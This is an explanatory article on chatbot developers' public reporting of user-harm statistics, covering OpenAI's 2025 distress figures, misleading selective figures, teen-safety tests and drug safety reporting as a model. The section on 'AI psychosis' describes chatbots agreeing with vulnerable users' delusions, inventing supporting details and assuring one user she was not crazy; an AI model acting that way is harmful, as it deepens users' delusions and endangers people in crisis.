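# Recurring Public Reports of User Harm Statistics from AI Chatbots

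## What chatbot developers have disclosed about users in crisis

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for schoolwork, office work and advice, and some of them also express loneliness, delusions or plans to kill themselves. The companies that run the chatbots can search these conversations for signs of distress and estimate how many users show them. Almost nobody else can, because the conversations are private. In a recurring public report of user harm statistics, a developer would publish such estimates on dates fixed in advance, much as medicine makers and social media platforms already report other kinds of safety data.

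Much of the debate about recurring public reports goes back to one blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In the post, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated the chatbot's default model to handle distressed users better, and claimed 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards. The post also included estimates of how many people were having such conversations.

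### The figures of October 2025

OpenAI counted three kinds of problems: possible psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy); suicidal planning or intent; and emotional attachment to ChatGPT that may come at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

| What the conversation shows | Share of users active in a given week | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
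|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (a wider category: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI published only the percentages. According to *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Irina Raicu's commentary from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, the head counts come from multiplying those percentages by 800 million, the weekly user count OpenAI's chief executive had recently given. The technology newsletter Platformer did the same calculation in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and called the results "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

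ChatGPT has grown since then. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million, which seems to be the company's latest count. If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those shares did hold.

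A *harm signal* is a sign in a conversation that the user may be in danger, such as a stated plan for suicide. *Prevalence* is the share of users, messages or conversations that show a given signal in a stated period. The *denominator* is the total used to calculate that share. For these numbers, it is either everyone who used ChatGPT in the week measured or all the messages they sent.

The message shares in the table are much smaller than the user shares because a single message can be enough to count a user. If a woman sends ChatGPT 200 messages in a week and one is about ending her life, she counts as one user with a signal, but only one in 200 of her messages carries it. The two suicide figures also cover different signals, since OpenAI included implicit signs when counting messages but only explicit ones when counting users. OpenAI gave no total number of messages, so the message shares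 can't be converted into counts.

OpenAI warned in a footnote that the categories overlap, since one person can show signs of both suicidal intent and emotional reliance. Adding the rows would therefore count some people more than once. Together, the three groups make up between 0.15% of weekly users, if the overlap is as large as possible, and 0.37%, if there is none. At 800 million weekly users, that is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

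These figures are weekly, so they don't show how many people are affected over a year. With 1.2 million people talking about suicidal plans each week, the yearly total would be between 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, and over 60 million, if they were entirely different people each week. OpenAI published nothing that would narrow this range.

### What OpenAI promised about later figures

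OpenAI described its estimates as an initial analysis that might change materially as its definitions and methods developed and its users' behaviour changed. It said the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can shift the result a lot. Its classifier, the automated system that flags conversations as showing a signal, also flags some that are harmless. OpenAI ended the post by warning that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

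The warning is fair, and a company that gave none would deserve less trust. But it also means that later figures may be hard to compare with earlier ones. If OpenAI announced next month that the share of users with signs of suicidal planning had fallen from 0.15% to 0.10%, a reader could not tell whether fewer people were planning suicide or OpenAI had changed what it counts as planning.

OpenAI also did not say whether or when it would publish again. It said that it would keep measuring, and it committed to adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs on future models. Those tests use deliberately difficult conversations to check how a model replies. They don't measure how many real users are in distress, so the commitment is not a promise to report that number.

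### Signal, harm and cause

The number of people who show a harm signal is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number who come to harm. Three people might each tell ChatGPT on the same evening that they intend to kill themselves. One phones a friend after the chatbot suggests it, another goes to sleep and feels better, and the third makes an attempt. All three count equally towards the 0.15%. Someone else who has only ever asked ChatGPT for recipes may die by suicide that night, and the figure would not include them.

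A chatbot caused an injury only if the person would not have suffered it, or would have suffered less, without the chatbot. Any service with 800 million weekly users will have many suicidal users, whether it helps them, harms them or makes no difference. Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, showing that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

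Those survey figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's. They cover a year instead of a week and one country instead of the world, and the figure for young adults counts suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI's user figure counts explicit planning or intent. People also tell a chatbot only some of what they feel. The gap between 0.15% and 12.6% is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT users are unusually well. OpenAI's count of 1.2 million users also does not show that ChatGPT harmed them.

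### What the clinical research can and cannot establish

Research on the question is recent and limited. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) searched for work on how chatbots like ChatGPT might damage mental health. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system these chatbots run on.) They kept 119 of 3,137 articles. Only seven of the 119 dealt mainly with psychosis, and some of those were theoretical.

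The review's best-supported finding is that chatbots have often answered inappropriately in vignette studies, in which researchers present a chatbot with a scripted case and compare its answer with clinical standards. These results go out of date quickly because the models change. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. These tests do not measure how many real people are in danger.

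Diel and colleagues also found that people who use chatbots in a dependent way tend to report more mental health symptoms. This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Heavy use may worsen symptoms, or people who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more.

The same difficulty affects research on "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that appear or deepen during intense chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, treat the term as a provisional label, not a diagnosis. They suggest a loop in which a vulnerable user confides an odd belief, the chatbot agrees and perhaps invents supporting details, and the user returns more convinced. They think it equally plausible that the illness comes first and leads to heavy use, which then worsens the illness.

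Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief and assuring her that she was not crazy. This case is among the most direct evidence available, but it is still ambiguous because she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. They also describe a Danish study of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. Calculating a rate of harm would require knowing how many of the patients whose notes were studied used chatbots, and their clinicians may not have asked.

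The best-known evidence on suicide comes from lawsuits. Several families have sued over deaths that followed long exchanges with a chatbot. By February 2026, a California court had combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and more were expected. Diel and colleagues point out that these claims, which no court had yet decided, don't represent users in general or prove causation. Even if a verdict established what happened to one person, it would not show how often such harm occurs.

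It is reasonable to believe that chatbots have reinforced some people's delusions and have answered some suicidal people badly. Nobody has shown how many people this has happened to, or how many of them would have been safe otherwise. Answering the second question would take studies that follow similar people over time, with and without heavy chatbot use, and record whether the use or the symptoms came first. OpenAI's figures don't directly answer either question, but they do give the size of the population in which the harm could occur, and researchers have no comparable source. The figures still call for some caution because, as Diel and colleagues note, they rest on OpenAI's own classifiers and no outsider has verified them.

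### Who asked for regular reports, and what followed

The first prominent call for OpenAI to publish such figures regularly came within a day of the post, in a New York Times opinion piece by Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in late 2024. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would let verified adults use it for erotica, and Adler wanted proof. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's condensed reprint of the piece, Adler asks OpenAI for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. Adler calls the October figures a small step, but objects that OpenAI gave no earlier ones, so nobody could tell whether matters had improved.

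Adler also warned more generally, in an earlier essay that Raicu quotes, that AI companies are more willing to publish material that makes them look good. A fixed timetable would partly address this problem, since a company that has to report every quarter cannot wait for a quarter with good results.

A week after the post, the Institute for Technology Law & Policy at Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not explaining why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, for not describing its method in detail, and for not committing to regular updates. The institute asked for real-time disclosure, clear and consistent criteria, and measurements over a long enough period for the public to judge whether harms are falling. That goes well beyond Adler's quarterly report, and real-time figures for such rare signals might fluctuate too much to be useful. Consistent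 criteria seem more important, because without them even frequent figures would not show a trend.

Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated data in six months or a year. Both dates have passed, and OpenAI does not appear to have repeated its estimates. Its February 2026 update described new safety features and new ways of testing models but gave no new prevalence figures.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, fewer than 2% of teenagers used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Reuters reported no figures on how many teenagers showed signs of distress.

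On the same day, Common Sense Media published its own test of ChatGPT's teen version, using more than a dozen accounts. The non-profit found that parents often got late alerts, or none, when the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, and Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough.

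More than thirteen months later, the public still has only one estimate of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis. It covers a single week and comes with a warning that the next estimate may not match it. Should OpenAI and its competitors publish such figures on a fixed schedule, and should the law require them to while OpenAI is still changing its definitions of the signals?

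## How a single or selected figure misleads

The figures OpenAI has published about distressed users may all be accurate and still mislead a careful reader. A company that decides what to publish, and when, can leave out the previous year's number or average a few people in trouble with many who are fine.

### No trend

The October 2025 estimates cover a single week, so, as Adler objected, they can't show whether matters were getting better or worse.

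Growth in the user base makes a single figure more misleading, because the share of users affected can fall while their number rises. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming over 1 billion weekly users, up from 800 million, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the non-profit Common Sense Media. Suppose the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.13% over that period. OpenAI could truthfully announce a 13% decline, even though the number of people in that group had risen from 1.2 million to 1.3 million a week. Readers could see both changes only if OpenAI gave the share and the number of people at both dates.

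OpenAI does publish other figures as a series, including a quarterly update on who uses ChatGPT, with changes by age, country and inferred gender. A report from the same programme, called Signals, charts each age group's share of messages from July 2024 to November 2025 as a 28-day moving average. These figures are easier to produce than distress figures, because counting messages doesn't require interpreting them. But the company clearly has the staff and experience to publish figures regularly, and so far it has done so for adoption. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also excludes users under 18.

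### A date of the company's choosing

OpenAI released one version of ChatGPT's default model on 15 August 2025 and a safer one on 3 October. On 27 October, it published its distress figures and reported that the safer version gave 65 to 80% fewer undesired replies.

If the new version gives 65% fewer bad replies, the old one gave nearly three times as many, and an 80% reduction means the old one gave five times as many. People in distress talked to the old version for seven weeks. During that period OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which credited GPT-5, the model family both versions belong to, with over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than its predecessor. The public was told in August and again in October that the model had improved, but was not told, while the August version was in use, how often it gave bad replies.

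There may be an innocent explanation. OpenAI may not have had good measurements until October, and companies like to announce a problem together with its solution. But this still means that bad figures come out only after someone has fixed the problem they describe, and figures for unfixed problems may never come out. Facebook went further in 2021, when it held back a finished report on its most-viewed posts.

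The timing of OpenAI's report on teenagers raises the same question. OpenAI published it on the same day that Common Sense Media released its critical test of the teen version, and had already seen a draft of that test for factual review. Nothing shows that OpenAI chose the day because of the test, but committing to the date months earlier would have removed the doubt.

### Relative improvements without absolute rates

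The claim of 65 to 80% combines three estimates. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% for severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. All three estimates compare the October version with the August one in real conversations ("production traffic").

Readers would want to know the *response failure rate*, which is the share of conversations showing a harm signal in which the chatbot's reply breaks a stated standard. They can't work it out from a relative reduction alone. OpenAI's claim of a 65% reduction would be true if the share of replies to suicidal users that fell short had dropped from 20% in the August version to 7%, and also if it had dropped from 1% to 0.35%. If, for simplicity, each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning got one reply that mattered, 84,000 people a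 week would still be getting a bad one in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

The published reductions also don't show which kinds of failure became rarer. OpenAI counted every reply that did "not fully comply" with its guidelines, so a reply that omitted a helpline may count the same as one that encouraged a delusion. The total could fall by 65% mostly because minor lapses became rarer. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credited the improved model and "additional safeguards" together, so the contribution of each is unknown. OpenAI also counted failures per reply, but a user's chance of seeing one depends on the length of the conversation. If 1% of replies fail, and failures are independent, someone who gets 50 replies has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure. Cutting the rate per reply by 65% would lower that chance to about 16%, a reduction of 59%.

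OpenAI did publish absolute rates, but for something else. It also tests models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad reply, so that even a good model fails some of them and progress can be measured. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on these tests. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the October model with the older GPT-4o.

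| Kind of conversation | Fewer undesired replies in real use, October against August version | Fewer undesired replies according to clinicians, October version against GPT-4o | Replies failing the hard automated test, August version | Replies failing the hard automated test, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 73% | 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 23% | 9% |
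| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 3% |

OpenAI reported the automated results as pass rates, and on suicide and self-harm the model went from 77% to 91%. The test conversations were selected for difficulty, and OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The 91% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT answers 91% of suicidal users properly, or that it fails 9% of them, which at 1.2 million people would be 108,000 a week. Most real conversations are easier than the test ones, so 9% is probably too high an estimate of the share of real replies that fail, if OpenAI grades both by the same standard. The published results don't set a lower limit on that share.

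Percentages from different evaluations can't be combined. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and in October that the new version gave 65% fewer than the August one. Multiplying the two would imply that the October version gave at least 74% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, but the clinicians put the reduction at 39%. These figures can differ without any being wrong, because they come from different conversations and different graders. The clinicians themselves agreed on a reply only 71 to 77% of the time. A press release could quote any of these numbers as "the" improvement, and the figure OpenAI put at the top of its post had the largest reductions and no absolute rate.

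The model very likely did get better. Real traffic, clinicians and automated tests all indicated improvement in all three areas, and a drop from 73% to 8% on the same test is hard to explain by chance. The share of real replies that failed in October, given for each area, would have made it much clearer how good the model had become for the people using it.

### Averages and heavy users

OpenAI's report on teenagers gave an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and a figure of fewer than 2% for use of more than three hours straight. Both figures should probably reassure most parents.

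In a hypothetical group of 200 teenagers, 197 use ChatGPT for 11 minutes a day and three use it for four hours. The average is 14.4 minutes, and 1.5% are above three hours, so this group fits both of OpenAI's figures. The three heavy users account for a quarter of the group's total time on the chatbot. If dependence and delusions develop in long sessions, these three are the ones to worry about, but they raise the average by only 3.4 minutes. At the same rate, a million teenagers would include 15,000 who use the chatbot for more than three hours a day.

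The 2% figure shows that heavy users exist, which an average doesn't, but it would be more useful with a stated time period. The Reuters story carried by Geo News doesn't make clear whether fewer than 2% of teenagers have a three-hour session on a given day, in a month, or ever. If the figure is daily, and different teenagers have these sessions on different days, the share who have one at some point in a month could be many times larger.

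Time spent using a chatbot is also a poor measure of harm. A teenager who spends four hours on a programming project may be well, while one who types a single message about wanting to die may be in great danger. Even a detailed table of minutes per day would not show which teenager might be in danger.

OpenAI reported that nearly half of the teen conversations with a break reminder paused or ended within five minutes of it, and presented this as a sign that its measures work. But many long chats would have ended in those five minutes anyway. Measuring the reminder's effect would require withholding it from a random group of equally long chats and comparing how many ended. The figure also covers only conversations in which a reminder appeared, and there may be few of them. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute saw two reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts on teen accounts, both in single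 chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats.

### Silence about the measures that might look bad

OpenAI published its teen figures in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post filed under product news. After an opening part on early usage, the post covers a college application planner, support for Boston Children's Hospital, and flashcards and quizzes. Reuters reported no harm rate from it, nor any response failure rate or count of the alerts OpenAI sends to parents when it detects a crisis. OpenAI's earlier *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) gave another favourable figure, that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That figure would include a teenager who asks one homework question and spends the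 rest of the week discussing self-harm.

Common Sense Media looked for what OpenAI had left out. Testers posing as teenagers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and half after. To test the alerts, they set up more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters: a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and two girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, and none produced an alert.

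OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to mention this. If a tester linked an account and started typing straight away, even an hour-long conversation would have ended before the system was active. The institute didn't say how many of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so the number of fair trials is unknown. Even 13 fair trials without an alert would be weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that caught one in five such conversations would still miss 13 in a row about once in 18 attempts. The test is good evidence that parents can't rely on the alerts, but it does little to show that alerts on new accounts never arrive.

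The institute also concluded that alerts depend on weeks of troubling conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. Its data don't establish this. It received only four alerts, all from two accounts it had used for longer crisis tests, and those accounts differed from the new ones in other ways, such as being paid rather than free. By the institute's dates, one suicide alert came on 28 August, three days after it began testing the new version. That doesn't fit well with a need for weeks of history, unless the account had been in use before. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it came within an hour. Alerts may have become faster, though this evidence is very thin.

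The best part of the test is its comparison of results before and after the launch. Both times, testers used 13-year-olds' accounts to run the same 201 mental health prompts, which child psychiatrists had marked in advance as needing a crisis resource.

| What ChatGPT's replies did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline (all 201 prompts) | 33% | 23% |
| Named any hotline, professional or medical resource (all 201 prompts) | 77% | 74% |
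| Urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult (all 201 prompts) | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis hotline (suicide and self-harm prompts) | 88% | 77% |
| Named a crisis hotline (depression prompts) | 63% | 3% |
| Named a crisis hotline (substance use prompts) | 4% | 58% |

This table could support two equally truthful press releases with opposite messages. One could be about ChatGPT now sending 94% of teenagers in crisis to a trusted adult and naming a hotline fourteen times as often when they mention drugs, and the other about hotlines almost disappearing from its replies about depression. The institute's own summary is closer to the second. Its account of crisis support begins with ChatGPT missing more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but the miss rate was already 23% before, and the difference is about six replies out of 201, which could be chance. Readers can see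 that this opening is selective because the summary gives the improvements further down. The institute also warned that it couldn't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of other changes between July and September, since OpenAI changes its models often.

The Youth AI Safety Institute is not entirely disinterested, because its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the web edition of the test, discloses this and says the institute keeps full editorial control. The institute also sets a strict pass mark. It expects a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, on the grounds that a miss can be fatal, and accepts lower precision in return.

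The argument over alerts depended on a dozen invented teenagers, but OpenAI should be able to count how many real teen accounts are linked to a parent, how many conversations on those accounts its systems flagged, how many alerts it sent, and how long the typical alert took. The institute complained that OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features that would let a parent or school check its claims. At the launch in August, OpenAI said it planned to keep publishing what it learns about safe AI use by teenagers, according to a summary by Spielwarenmesse, the organiser of Nuremberg's toy fair. Without a list of measures to report, OpenAI could keep that promise by publishing only minutes of use per day.

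### What selective publication did to antidepressants

Medicine has better evidence than the technology industry on how selected figures mislead, because regulators hold data that the public never saw. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the disappointing ones. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for the same trials.

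The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought made the result look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. Selective publication made the drugs' average effect look about a third larger than it was.

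The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real effect. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. A distortion like this can build up without anyone intending it, if people are somewhat keener to write up, submit and print good news.

In Study 329, the selection occurred within a single trial and concerned harm. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, funded the eight-week trial, in which 275 adolescents with major depression took a placebo, an older drug or the company's antidepressant, paroxetine. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) reported that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. It listed five cases of suicidal thoughts or gestures on paroxetine under "emotional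 lability", a term for rapid mood changes.

Fourteen years later, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues re-examined the company's trial report and individual patients' records in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. They counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour among the 93 on paroxetine, against no more than two of the 87 on placebo. Some of the reanalysts had criticised the trial for years, and the original investigators stood by their paper. But the rise from five cases to 11 came largely from reading the records and classifying suicidal behaviour as such. By then GSK had pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included promoting paroxetine for children, and had paid $3 billion to settle those and other claims.

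A chatbot developer could repeat both mistakes without publishing a false number. It could measure ten things and release only the four that improved, or file suicidal conversations under a vague heading such as "sensitive topics". Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a complete list. Nobody could do the same for chatbots, because there is no such list of the measurements that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic have made of their users' distress.

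### Whether readers should treat silence as bad news

Economists have argued that selective reporting should not matter much. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions companies will reveal everything voluntarily, because buyers assume the worst of any that stay silent.

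Suppose five chatbot companies have response failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%. Each knows its own rate and can publish it or keep quiet, but can't lie. If all five keep quiet, users assume each is at the average of 3%, so the companies at 1% and 2% publish to show they are better. Users then assume the silent companies are at 4%, so the company at 3% publishes too. That raises the assumed rate to 4.5%, so the company at 4% also publishes, and users can infer that the one silent company is at 5%. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it worked for chatbots, users could learn every company's rate without a law or schedule requiring publication.

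Users can infer a bad figure from a company's silence only if they know the company has the figure. If some companies have never measured their failure rate, users can't tell them apart from a company that is withholding a bad one. OpenAI showed in October 2025 that it can estimate prevalence, so its silence since then is more informative than that of a small company with no classifier.

A developer's silence suggests bad results only if publishing also carries little risk, and for OpenAI the risk is substantial. The company faces lawsuits over users' deaths, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want an official count of bad replies to suicidal users. Even a developer with good results might decide that the reputational gain isn't worth the legal risk, so its silence could just as easily be due to caution.

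The unravelling argument also assumes that a company can't lie and that everyone agrees which numbers are good. Without audits, readers have to trust the developer's own count. A high prevalence of suicidal conversations could mean that a chatbot makes people worse, that its classifier catches more cases, or that unhappy people trust it. If nobody knows whether 0.15% is good or bad, users can't assume the worst about a company that withholds its figure. Unravelling is more likely to work for response failure rates, where lower is better as long as the standard is the same.

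Finally, users have to notice the silence and work out what it implies, and the evidence suggests that many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and another had to guess it. The informed players revealed high numbers and kept quiet about low ones, and the guessers guessed too high when they were told nothing. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found something similar in supermarkets. Before American law required nutrition labels, the makers of low-fat salad dressings labelled them voluntarily and most makers of fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost market share once labels became compulsory. The labels would have changed little if shoppers had already been assuming the worst about unlabelled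 bottles.

Shoppers buy salad dressing repeatedly and can compare bottles side by side, but a parent choosing a chatbot has much less to go on and may not know that a company could publish a failure rate. So the economic argument seems to deserve only modest weight here. Journalists, researchers and regulators can reasonably treat OpenAI's silence as mildly bad news, but it would be optimistic to expect that to make the company publish the numbers.

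### What a one-off figure is good for

Before October 2025, an outsider asked how many ChatGPT users discuss suicidal plans in a week could have said ten thousand or ten million with about equal confidence. OpenAI's estimate of about 1.2 million narrowed that range. Even if it is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true number is between 400,000 and 3.6 million, which is enough to establish that the problem deserves serious staff and money. Readers learned this on the day of publication, without waiting two years for a trend.

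A series started too early can also mislead. If a new version of the classifier wrongly flags two more harmless users in every 10,000, the published share rises from 0.15% to 0.17%. At a billion weekly users, a headline could then report 200,000 more people planning suicide when that number had not changed. Readers will treat quarterly figures with two decimal places as measurements of a trend, even if footnotes warn against it. A company that has promised comparability may also keep a poor definition because improving it would break the series.

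Critics' assessments can also be hard to compare over time. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and again in 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute cautioned that the two assessments don't directly measure how the product changed, because the tests had changed in between. That limitation was not a reason to forgo the second assessment.

Reactions to published figures can also punish candour. OpenAI published numbers that its competitors did not, and got alarming headlines for it. If publishing once mainly brings demands to keep publishing, other companies may choose never to start. That is a reason to welcome rough first estimates and be patient about their flaws, but the estimates still need repeating. OpenAI made its estimate for a product with 800 million weekly users and a model it has since replaced several times, so the figure describes current use a little less well each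 month.

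## How periodic safety reports work for medicines

The law sets the dates when a drug company must report on the safety of its medicine, so the company can't wait for a year with good results. The report goes to a regulator that can take the medicine off the market. Since 2025, psychiatrists and health researchers have proposed similar monitoring for chatbots.

Regulators demand periodic safety reports because clinical trials miss rare harms. If a drug causes severe liver injury in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a one in four chance of including a single case. If a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the injury. Trials also tend to exclude people with other illnesses, and trial doctors watch their patients more closely than a family doctor can.

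A company sets out what it has learned since approval in a *periodic safety update report* (PSUR). Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the current format in 2012 through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, and renamed the document the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report. The FDA's *E2C(R2) Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report (PBRER)* (2016) is the American edition of that agreement. European law keeps the older name, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) explains the European rules. (Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects.)

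### How a company puts a report together

Suppose a company starts selling a new sleeping pill in the European Union on 1 March 2024, and no other country has approved it before. Its first report covers the six months to 31 August, the *data lock point*, when data collection for the report closes. This date depends on when the pill was first approved, so the company can't extend the period to dilute a bad month. If something important happens in September, while staff are still writing the report, they describe it in a separate section for late-breaking information.

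The company counts the suspected side effects it has heard about and shows two totals side by side. The *interval* total covers the period since the last data lock point, and the *cumulative* total goes back to the first approval. Suppose a later report lists 12 cases of serious liver injury in the interval and 20 cumulatively. The interval total may show a recent change, while the cumulative total gives doctors more cases to study.

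The company also has to estimate how many people took the pill, because neither total means much without a denominator. The FDA prefers a count of patients, but it accepts substitutes such as prescriptions or patient-days, and allows sales figures only when a company has nothing better. If patients took the pill for a combined 40,000 years during the interval and 100,000 years since launch, the interval rate is 3 cases per 10,000 patient-years, up from 1.3 in all earlier periods (8 cases in 60,000 patient-years). The pill may have become more dangerous, for instance because doctors now prescribe it to sicker people, or a news story may have prompted more doctors to report cases.

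A new way of estimating exposure can also change the rate. If the company switches from sales to prescriptions and gets 50,000 patient-years for the interval instead of 40,000, the rate falls from 3 to 2.4 even though no one's health has changed. The FDA therefore expects a company that changes its method to give both calculations in the report that introduces the change. OpenAI warns of the same problem when it says its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. It could follow the drug rule by running its old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

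The next step is to evaluate *safety signals*. In drug safety, a signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a problem nobody had linked to it, or that a known problem is more common or more severe than people thought. A safety signal is different from a harm signal in a conversation, such as a message about suicide. Evidence that a new version of a chatbot makes such messages more common would be a safety signal.

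The company lists every safety signal that it was still evaluating at the data lock point or had closed during the period. For each signal, it gives the date it learned of it, the source, the main evidence and what it plans to do. The company may close a signal by refuting it or by accepting it as a potential or identified risk, and must explain its decision. A regulator can compare the list with the previous one and ask what happened to any missing signal, much as researchers used the FDA's trial files to find the missing antidepressant results.

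Finally, the company weighs the pill's risks against its benefits separately for each approved use, and judges whether the label needs to change. The European Medicines Agency doesn't allow it to consider cost. The report must include every section, even if one only states that the company has nothing new.

The agency's guideline also lists ways companies get these reports wrong: they file late or not at all, leave out required information, ignore regulators' earlier requests, or dismiss cases without good reason. To make errors less likely, companies are supposed to check their totals against their own safety database and record exactly how they searched it. A regulator can then repeat the search, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the October 2025 figures.

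### How often companies report

Europe and the United States both require frequent reports on new drugs and fewer on old ones.

| | European default | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First years | Every six months for the first two years on the market | Every three months for three years after approval |
| Later years | Once a year for two years, then every three years | Once a year |
| Deadline | 70 days after the data lock point, or 90 days if the report covers more than a year | 30 days after the end of each quarter, or 60 days after the approval anniversary for a yearly report |
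| Reports in the first ten years | 8 | 19 |

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the official online text of the US federal regulation, requires periodic reports to include a summary, an account of what the company has done about safety, and a record of each individual case the company hasn't already sent in. European regulators mostly want analysis and don't routinely ask for lists of cases.

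The European default now applies only to medicines for which regulators haven't set a different schedule. Since 2012 the European Medicines Agency has published a list that gives each active substance a data lock point and a reporting frequency. All companies that sell the same substance and must report on it then cover it up to the same date, and regulators assess their reports together. Otherwise one company's figures might run to June and another's to November, and a difference between them might only reflect the months they covered. According to the agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the list is legally binding. The agency updates it every month, and changes take effect six months after publication.

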